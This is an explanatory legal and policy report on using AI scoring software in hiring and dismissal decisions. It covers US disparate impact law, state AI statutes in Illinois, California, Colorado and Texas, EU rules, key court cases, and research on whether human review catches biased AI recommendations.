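Disparate impact is the legal theory that a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it harms one protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. The Supreme Court read it into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more black workers than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

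Congress wrote the theory into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the three steps of a case:

1. The employee shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
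3. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

At the first step, an employee in group B would have to show that the program, rather than the assessors who reviewed its flags, caused the gap in dismissals. The 1991 statute relaxes this requirement if nobody can separate the parts of a decision process, which may matter for software when even the vendor cannot separate the effects of its inputs. The employee also needs the flag rates, which the employer has and is unlikely to volunteer.

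The third step could be the hardest to judge. Suppose the vendor removes customer ratings from the score. The program then flags 7.8% of group A and 8.5% of group B, so most of the gap disappears, but it finds 310 of the 400 poor performers instead of 320. A judge might consider the difference of ten people too small to matter and call the new score "equally effective", or might decide that a slightly less effective score does not qualify.

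Employees can also bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, but employers have an easier defence against claims based on age, because they only need to have relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring these claims. In those regions, older people therefore have more protection when software helps decide who is dismissed than when it helps decide who is hired.

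### The Uniform Guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have been the main federal guide to the second step since 1978, when four federal bodies adopted them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The Guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. They apply to "retention" as well as hiring and promotion, so they cover a program that helps decide who keeps a job.

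Under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has a disparate impact should validate it, using any of three kinds of study. A criterion-related study shows that scores correlate with some measure of good work, such as supervisors' ratings. A content study shows that the procedure samples the job itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the procedure measures a characteristic, such as patience, that matters for the job.

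This comes closer than any other federal document to requiring what NIST only recommends, but the Guidelines set no minimum accuracy. They generally treat a procedure as related to job performance if the relationship is statistically significant. The invented program is wrong about 60% of the people it flags, but it would still pass that test easily because the other 40% are below standard, compared with 4% of all staff.

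The paperwork is heavy. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It also objects that employers often cannot know whether a procedure has a disparate impact until they have studied it.

### Where disparate impact stands in late 2026

In an executive order on April 23, 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Neither step changed Title VII, which only Congress can amend.

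The Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects "without regard to an employer's likely intent" and so push employers to make decisions based on race. It reads disparate impact as only a way to uncover hidden intentional discrimination. Under this view, an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and an employee who proposes an alternative loses if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

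The invented program would almost certainly be lawful on this reading. An employer is plainly acting rationally if it uses flags that are ten times better than chance to choose whose work to examine. Dismissing everyone flagged is probably rational too, even though 60% of them do satisfactory work. The employee who proposed dropping customer ratings would also lose, because the employer could point to the ten poor performers the revised program misses.

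The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, since the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. The office concludes from the case that the threat of liability drives employers to make decisions based on race even where no liability exists.

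Former officials dispute this. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarises a response in which a group of them point out that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and omits how the majority reconciled the two parts of the statute. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the law forbids only *unjustified* disparate impact, and that employers have responded by dropping requirements that had little to do with the job. Burrows also considers this prohibition one of the few legal incentives to check that automated hiring systems work as advertised.

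Burrows seems right about the incentive, since an employer that only has to act rationally has much less reason to pay for a validation study. But the concern about decisions by race also has some basis. An employer that discovers the gap between groups A and B may be tempted to raise the flagging threshold for group B alone. Title VII expressly forbids different cut-off scores by race in tests for hiring and promotion, and its general ban on discrimination would very likely prohibit the same adjustment in dismissals. Dropping customer ratings for everyone is much safer, but the Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. If an employer dropped the ratings because they measured queues and customers' prejudices instead of work, it would therefore do well to record that reason.

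Federal agencies have been removing the Guidelines from their rules. The Office of Personnel Management deleted references to them from the federal hiring rules, effective July 31, 2026. The law firm Ntlakis expects this to have limited effect on private employers. On August 21 the Department of Labor published a rule rescinding its version for federal contractors, effective October 26, according to HR Daily Advisor. In October the EEOC also withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, but said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted because of it.

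The EEOC's own copy of the Guidelines was the last major piece. The National Law Review reports that the agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind it, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. As of early December, the final rule does not appear to be out.

Even after that, Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes, "disparate impact liability will not disappear". The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion guides federal agencies, but courts decide what Title VII means. Employees and applicants can still sue, as applicants have done in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a software vendor, but they no longer have an agency willing to investigate and pay for such a case. An employer that follows the administration's reading could still lose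 in court to a former employee, possibly years later and under a different administration.

### State and city rules

States can forbid more than Congress does, and several rules written for AI now apply to employment. These rules differ most in whether they cover dismissal.

| Rule | Applies from | Reaches dismissal? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | January 1, 2026 | Yes | Avoid AI with a discriminatory effect; tell employees that AI is in use |
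| California civil rights regulations | October 1, 2025 | Yes | Follow state discrimination law when using automated systems; keep records for four years |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | January 1, 2027 | Yes, if no human is properly involved | Give notice and access to information; offer an opt-out or a human appeal |
| New York City Local Law 144 | 2023 | No, only hiring and promotion | Commission a yearly bias audit; publish a summary; notify candidates |

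Illinois's HB 3773 matters most for the gap between groups A and B. It explicitly covers discharge and discipline, and it bans uses of AI that have "the effect" of discriminating, whatever the employer intended. It also forbids using postal codes as a stand-in for a protected group. An employer in Illinois could fully comply with the federal government's new position and still break state law.

California's civil rights regulations apply the state's existing discrimination law, including disparate impact, to automated systems. They do not require employers to test for bias, but evidence of testing, or the lack of it, can count in a lawsuit. The invented employer's comparison of assessors' judgments with the program's flags would therefore have some value in court. It could also hurt the employer if it showed a significant gap between groups, because an employee's lawyer could use it as evidence.

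The privacy rules that take effect in January work quite differently. They apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains. Involvement means that a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The rules list termination among the significant decisions. An employer whose managers simply approve each flag would have to tell employees in advance how the program works, and let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. An employer with assessors who really examine the work would owe none of this. (Colorado's new law, which starts on the same day, also catches tools that only influence a decision.)

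California exempts a hiring tool from the opt-out and the appeal only if it assesses nothing but an applicant's ability to do the job, works for that purpose, and does not discriminate unlawfully. Zweifel-Keegan describes this exemption as covering admission, acceptance and hiring decisions, so it would not apply to an employer that uses the same tool for dismissals. The rules cover only businesses that have more than about $28 million in revenue, handle the data of 100,000 or more people or households, or make most of their money by selling or sharing personal data.

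California legislators had wanted a broader rule. SB 7, a 2025 bill, would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. Legislators returned to the idea in 2026, so a Californian employer should check the current statutes before relying on the privacy rules alone. Connecticut's new duty is lighter. It requires employers to disclose AI's role in lay-offs but does not restrict whom they may lay off.

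New York City's law would not cover the dismissal program. If the employer used a similar program to screen applicants, it would need an independent audit, less than a year old, comparing selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. It would also have to publish a summary of the audit and give candidates ten business days' notice. The law does not require the audit to reach any particular result. An employer whose audit finds that the program selects one group half as often as another has complied once it publishes that number, although rejected applicants may be able to use it as the first step in a Title VII case.

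### What European law requires

Article 30 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives workers a right to protection against unjustified dismissal, and national law supplies the details. In Germany, for example, an employer with more than ten staff must justify dismissing anyone who has worked there for over six months. If employees have elected a works council to represent them, the employer must also consult it before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. A court would want to know what the employee had done wrong and usually whether the employer had given a warning. A software flag that is correct 40% of the time would be weak evidence of wrongdoing and no evidence that the employer had given a warning.

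These laws are much older than the AI-specific ones, and they probably do more to protect employees from a bad program. They apply no matter how the employer reached its decision, so nobody has to prove that software was involved.

The EU AI Act adds duties for the software itself. Its list of high-risk purposes includes recruitment, promotion, termination of employment, and monitoring and evaluating people at work. A score that a vendor sells only for coaching would probably still count as high-risk, because it evaluates performance. High-risk systems are legal but must meet certain conditions.

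The vendor must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions, which would entitle the hypothetical employer to a figure it would otherwise have to negotiate for. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical threshold, and the vendor is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

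The employer has to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This goes further than NIST's suggestion to explain outputs, because the employee has a right to the explanation, which must cover the decision as well as the score.

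None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. EPIC had asked NIST to denounce this technology in 2022. With the ban, the EU settled whether to use AI at all in one narrow case.

Employees can already challenge fully automated dismissals, without waiting for the AI Act, under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, which clearly include losing a job. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented.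 Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

The reach of Article 22 depends largely on the meaning of "solely". In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, which concerned a German company that supplied credit scores to banks but left the lending decisions to them, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an employer cannot safely avoid Article 22 by having a manager sign whatever the program recommends. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

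The Platform Work Directive sets the strictest rule but covers the fewest people, only those who work through digital labour platforms, such as food couriers. A human being must take any decision to suspend or end their account or contract, even if the worker has consented to an automated decision. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write this into national law. Workers the directive doesn't cover, such as warehouse staff, have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and its exceptions.

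### The Houston teachers

American public employees often have protection closer to Europe's. If a statute or contract gives them a right to keep their job, the Constitution requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking it away. Teachers in Houston relied on this requirement in the best-known US case about dismissal by algorithm.

The Houston Independent School District rated its teachers partly by "value added", an estimate of how much their pupils' test scores had grown compared with those of similar pupils across Texas. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with software that it treated as a trade secret. The district used low ratings as a ground for ending teachers' contracts. It did not check the calculations itself or pay anyone else to do so.

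The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. They argued that the scores were unreliable and that no teacher could find out whether a particular score was right. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith treated the two arguments very differently in his May 2017 ruling.

The teachers lost their argument about reliability because the Constitution only required the district's policy to be rationally connected to its aim of better teaching. The judge accepted that governments may use "blunt tools" that bring marginal results, even if better measures might exist.

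The judge let the case go to trial on the question of whether teachers could check their scores. A data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could produce a wrong score, and the teachers had no way of detecting either. Their expert witness could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the software than any teacher would get. Known mistakes were also difficult to correct, because each score depended on comparisons with other teachers. Recalculating one could change all the rest, and the district was unwilling to rerun the whole analysis for one person.

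The judge let SAS keep its formula secret, reasoning that if a secret formula is incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is for the public body to stop using it for such decisions. The district settled before trial in October 2017. It agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

The case is a limited precedent because a single trial court issued the ruling before any trial, and the ruling rests on a constitutional right that private at-will employees do not have. If the invented employer were a private company in Houston using the same software, its staff could not have brought this claim. The case is still a useful warning for public bodies, because the district lost on a point that accuracy testing would not have fixed. Even if the scores had been highly accurate on average,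 a teacher with a wrong score could not have shown that it was wrong.

### Who pays for a mistake

The legal protection for the 24 people wrongly dismissed in the earlier example depends almost entirely on where they live. In most US states they bear the loss themselves, apart from unemployment benefits. If they can prove disparate impact, a court can order reinstatement and back pay, but federal law allows no damages for distress unless the discrimination was intentional. In France, someone dismissed without a valid reason receives compensation on a statutory scale that rises with length of service to a maximum of 20 months' pay. A company that counts only its own losses can use that scale as a rough estimate of W, the loss from a wrongful dismissal.

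The table takes the six open decisions in turn.

| Open decision | United States | European Union | What the employer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI at all | No general limit on private employers | AI Act bans inferring emotions at work; human must decide for platform workers | Almost every other use |
| How much error to tolerate | No figure in any statute | No figure; vendor must state accuracy from December 2027 | The acceptable error rate |
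| Which measure of fairness to apply | Title VII and state laws forbid some unequal effects and different cut-offs by race | National and EU discrimination law | Which comparisons to run, and how large a gap to accept within the law |
| How much weight to give the output | Mostly open; California's rules apply if no human is properly involved | GDPR restricts fully automated decisions; dismissal law demands a valid reason | How far a flag counts as one factor among several |
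| What reasons to give | Few duties for private employers; fair procedure for many public employees | Dismissal law, GDPR and, from December 2027, the AI Act | How much to explain beyond the legal minimum |
| Who bears the remaining risk | Usually the employee, unless the dismissal broke a law or contract | The employer pays if a court finds the dismissal unjustified | Any severance, reinstatement or compensation beyond that |

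## Does following a framework protect an organisation in law?

Following a framework gives an employer little direct legal protection. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have changed this, but repealed it before it took effect. Texas has a narrower defence that few employers are likely to need. Elsewhere, a company can usually offer its framework records as evidence, but a judge may find that they do not resolve the issue in the case.

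### Colorado's first AI law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to high-risk systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision is one that affects a person's access to employment, housing, credit or similar goods.

An employer using such a system would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and would have needed a risk management programme. The act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging whether that programme was reasonable.

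The act also offered a defence to a company that discovered and cured its violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that was following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company that followed a framework perfectly but never noticed the discrimination could not have used this defence. The defence applied only to actions brought by the state attorney general, so it would not have protected a company against an employee suing under Title VII.

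The act was unpopular with business from the start. Governor Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*. Legislators later postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The AI company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, arguing that designing and training AI models is protected speech. The law firm Proskauer reports that the US Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. One of the department's main arguments was that a state violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent *unintentional* disparate impact.

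Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The table shows what changed for employers.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessments and annual reviews | Required | Not required |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Not required |
| Separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No, but existing discrimination law still applies |
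| Defence for following NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if the company also found and cured the violation | No |
| Notice, explanation, correction and human review | Required | Required, in a different form |

The compliance vendor GLACIS (2026) still recommends following NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 in Colorado, but concedes that doing so is no longer a legal defence there.

### What Colorado requires from January 2027

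The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. An output does this if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The definition excludes clerical uses and tools that only summarise information for a person to review.

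The act appears to cover dismissals, although this has to be inferred from several provisions. Its definition of "consumer" includes employees, employment is one of its covered areas, and an "adverse outcome" includes a decision that "terminates" someone's access to an opportunity. An employer could argue that the act covers only employment that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", which sounds more like hiring. That seems the weaker reading, because it would give the references to employees and termination little effect in employment cases. But no court has had the chance to decide, and lawyers at Littler describe the law's reach mainly in terms of hiring (Argento, Gordon and Wang, in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*).

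Suppose the invented employer is in Colorado and dismisses the 312 people whose poor performance its assessors confirmed. It has to tell staff about the program before using it. Within 30 days of each dismissal, it has to describe the decision and the program's role in plain language, and explain how to ask for more information. An employee who asks can learn the program's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

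The employee can also have inaccurate data corrected. If a supervisor had entered false late arrivals, the employer would have to provide a way to correct them. The act does not require the employer to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so an employee whose attendance record is accurate but whose low customer ratings reflect long queues may have nothing to correct.

The employee can then request meaningful human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Argento and colleagues suggest that employers might argue a review is not commercially reasonable if paying for a parallel review process means the program is no longer worth its cost. Accepting this argument would excuse employers who bought software to avoid paying reviewers, and their employees are probably the ones who most need a review.

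The vendor, in turn, must tell the employer about the program's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The act does not specifically require an accuracy figure, so the employer may still have to negotiate for one. Both parties must keep records for three years.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a problem can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it first. The act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan notes.

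Complying with the act "is not a defense to" breaking any other law, and neither is relying on software. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) points out that employees and applicants can therefore still bring discrimination claims, including for disparate impact. In a case under state discrimination law, the court divides fault between vendor and employer. Neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other, although both can buy insurance. The vendor is not liable if the employer used the program in a way the vendor neither intended nor advertised, so an employer that uses a score sold for coaching to dismiss people may have to pay the whole cost.

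### The attorney general's rules

The act left many details to the attorney general, who filed draft rules in August 2026 and a revised draft on October 6. Under the revised draft, an output was presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, had been reviewed by the decision-maker, and was "consistent with the outcome". The employer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information.

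Business groups thought this went too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption treats correlation as causation. A careful reviewer and an accurate program will often reach the same conclusion independently, so the more accurate the program, the more often the presumption applies. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months to comply, and for permission to disclose categories of data sources instead of naming each one. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's.

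EPIC and two other advocacy groups had the opposite concern. They welcomed the rules as a step forward but warned that employers and other deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility.

The Chamber is right that agreement does not prove influence, but it seems reasonable to ask the employer for the proof, because the employer, not the employee, has the records of how it made the decision. The invented employer could show that its assessors rejected 488 of the program's 800 flags, which is good evidence that they did not defer to it. It would probably still owe the notices, because it used the flags to choose whose work to assess. The program therefore affected who lost their job, even if the assessors never saw a score.

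According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, though they were not yet final in early December. The rules keep a presumption, which now applies when an employer reviews a score or ranking before or during its decision. Evidence that can rebut the presumption includes the decision-maker's expertise, authority and time to conduct an independent review, and past decisions that went against the software. An employer that receives a request for human review must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without using AI to assist.

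Staney, who writes about hiring professionally, advises employers to prepare now, but the xAI lawsuit may give them longer than the January date suggests. On April 27, at the request of xAI and the attorney general, the court barred enforcement of the 2024 act and of any replacement passed in the same session. The bar lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and Staney reports that it was still in place on December 3. As Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the order, it covers violations that occur before the bar ends, so the attorney general could apparently never penalise an employer for failing to send a notice during the pause.

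### The Texas defence

Texas gives legal weight to NIST's guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was signed in June 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk management framework. A company that discovers the violation through testing or someone's feedback has the same protection without following any framework.

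The Generative AI Profile does not suit the dismissal program well, because the program produces only scores. The employer would presumably rely on NIST's main framework or ISO/IEC 42001 instead, since both are widely recognised.

The Texas act has limited reach in employment. Its definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context. Its ban on discrimination is not limited to consumers, so it protects employees and applicants, but it only prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate. Disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent.

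The invented employer has no such intent, so it would not need the defence even though its program flags group B more often than group A. The defence is more useful to a company that discovers that one of its managers set up a program to screen out older applicants. Even then, it applies only when the state attorney general sues under this act. The applicants could still sue under federal or state employment law, where the company could not use the defence.

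### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

In the EU, following certain standards can bring a legal advantage. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, known as harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a high-risk system that conforms to it has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees then has to show why.

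CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026, but it is not a harmonised standard, so a certificate does not create the presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A certificate also covers a company's processes, while the Act requires the vendor to show that a particular system meets its requirements and to address that system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A vendor could have excellent procedures and still sell software for dismissal decisions whose data are too poor to meet those requirements.

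The standards bodies are therefore preparing a separate standard on quality management, prEN 18286, which they put out for public comment in October 2025. It is built around the AI Act's list of what a vendor's quality system must contain, which includes a strategy for complying with the Act, data management, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents to the authorities, and procedures for testing before, during and after development. Other draft standards cover risk management, data quality, bias, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

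A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will already have some of this in place, such as assigned responsibilities, internal audits and supplier controls. It would need to add the parts specific to each product. For most employment software, the vendor then assesses its own conformity, without an outside body.

None of this gives the employer much protection. The presumption concerns the vendor's product, and the employer still has its own duties under the Act. The Act's preamble states that classifying a system as high-risk does not mean its use is lawful under other EU or national law. A German court could accept that the dismissal program met every harmonised standard and still rule that the employer should have given the employee a warning first.

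### Mobley v. Workday

Workday, which sells personnel software to thousands of employers, is the defendant in the best-known US lawsuit over AI in hiring. It also has more evidence than most companies that it follows AI risk management frameworks. In 2025 it announced that one outside firm had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001 and that another had attested that it followed NIST's framework. NIST does not certify organisations, so the attestation is the outside firm's opinion.

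Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He alleges that employers using Workday's software rejected more than 100 of his applications, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 the judge allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join if they applied through Workday's platform since September 2020. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

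Workday's certificate would not show whether its software had a disparate impact. The applicants do not have to prove that Workday was careless, because a disparate impact claim depends on what happened to the applications. An auditor who confirmed that Workday has a process for testing bias may not have checked the results for these jobs and applicants. A certificate issued in 2025 is also weak evidence of how the company managed its software in 2020.

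The tests themselves could help Workday much more. If it had compared selection rates by age for the relevant jobs and found no gap, the results would bear directly on the applicants' claim. A framework can prompt a company to run such tests, but a company that ran them without adopting any framework would have equally good evidence.

### When care matters

Care does count in some parts of the law, such as the "reasonable factor other than age" defence to disparate impact claims. In a 2012 regulation, the EEOC listed considerations for judging whether an employer's choice of factor was reasonable, including how far the employer assessed the effect on older workers and what it did to reduce the harm. NIST's measure and manage functions call for much the same work, so records of that work could help.

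They could also affect what a losing employer pays. An employee who wins an age case can recover double back pay if the violation was wilful, meaning the employer knew its conduct was illegal or recklessly disregarded that possibility. An employer that tested its software, took advice and acted on what it found is harder to describe as reckless.

In an ordinary negligence case, such as a suit over software that injured a patient, following a recognised framework is evidence of reasonable care. But a court can still decide that the industry's practice was too lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

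The same records can also help someone suing the organisation. Suppose an employer tests a hiring program and finds that it rejects 30% of applicants under 40 and 45% of older applicants. The employer traces part of the gap to the program's use of graduation years, removes them, and tests again. Its records support an argument that it acted reasonably. A second employer gets the same result, files it and keeps using the program unchanged. Both have evaluated and documented bias as NIST's MEASURE 2.11 describes, but the second employer's file could help an older applicant prove that it knew about the problem and did nothing.

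## Does human review make an AI-assisted decision sound?

Human review can catch an AI system's mistakes, but reviewers often repeat them. This matters because the frameworks and laws described so far leave much of the judgement to the last person who sees the output. Human review is also common. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

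NIST recommends that organisations define and document human oversight. A company that writes "a manager approves every flag" has arguably done both, even if the manager approves 800 flags in an afternoon. Colorado and California define human oversight more precisely.

### What counts as review in law

The Colorado General Assembly defines "meaningful human review" in its 2026 act. The table compares that definition with Zweifel-Keegan's summary of California's test for human involvement.

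| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | To make or change the decision | To approve, modify or override the decision |
| Evidence | The output and any other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence |
| Understanding | How to interpret and use the output | The output's intended use, limitations, kinds of input and main factors |
| Training | No separate requirement | Training in how to conduct the review |
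| Deference | No separate requirement | Must not "default to the system output" |

Colorado's definition is stricter, mainly because it requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence. The act does not define "primary evidence", but for a dismissal it presumably means the attendance records, finished work and customers' comments, not the score the program calculated from them. However, the reviewer only has to consider evidence that is available, so if an employer keeps little besides the scores, the reviewer will have little primary evidence to consider.

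The rule against simply accepting the AI's output is sensible but hard to check, because a manager's signature doesn't show whether they agreed with a flag after a morning's work or without opening the file.

Employers have more reason to review every case properly in California than in Colorado. California exempts employers who do so from its rules on automated decisions, while Colorado requires a review only for employees who ask for one.

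European data protection authorities use a shorter test for whether a decision is fully automated under the GDPR. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Dutch cases described below, summarises the test. A decision is not fully automated if a person plays a more than symbolic part in it and has the authority and competence to change it.

None of these definitions sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a reviewer could satisfy all of them and still be wrong most of the time.

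### Screening candidates with a biased program

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people follow biased recommendations. Their results cover 528 people recruited online in the United States and 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified.

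Participants chose without help in their first scenario. In the other three, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI program, but the researchers had decided in advance how biased these would be. Because participants had to choose three people, they normally chose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the researchers' statistical model estimated that participants favoured the white candidates.

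| Program's recommendations | Jobs paying $110,000–$135,000 | Jobs paying $30,000–$35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Both white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Both non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The researchers also tested a milder bias, modelled on that of real language models. For the better-paid jobs, this version favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time.

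Wilson told the university that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". But each participant saw the most extreme bias only once, as two recommended names on one list, and nobody could tell from two names that a program always favours white candidates. A manager who reviews dismissal flags one at a time has the same difficulty, because a gap between groups A and B only shows up across hundreds of flags.

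Distrusting the program's recommendations only partly protected participants from being influenced by them. Even those who considered the recommendations poor were 45% less likely to favour white candidates for the better-paid jobs when the program recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking an unconscious bias test beforehand shifted some choices by about 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for bias training.

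The experiment was limited because participants were not professional recruiters and nobody got or lost a job. The four qualified candidates were so similar that following the program did not mean choosing a worse one. The program also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught that mistake. The researchers excluded the 345 of 2,300 trials in which participants chose that candidate on their own. Those choices suggest that some people were not reading carefully, or that four minutes was too short.

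Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that policies calling for a human in the loop fall short. That criticism is fair for policies that require only a human in the loop. It is less clear that it applies to Colorado's definition, because the study's participants had no training in reviewing the program, no information about its limitations, and about a minute for each qualified candidate.

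### When people do catch mistakes

Professionals can become careless too. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed applications with AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI, who spent longer on each résumé and were less inclined to select the candidates it recommended. When a vendor improves its program, human review may therefore weaken, so the employer may not make fewer mistakes.

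The most encouraging evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, and could notice when a score did not fit.

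Those staff had roughly what Colorado calls primary evidence. The participants in Wilson's experiment had résumés, but these gave them no reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another, so only the recommendation distinguished the qualified candidates.

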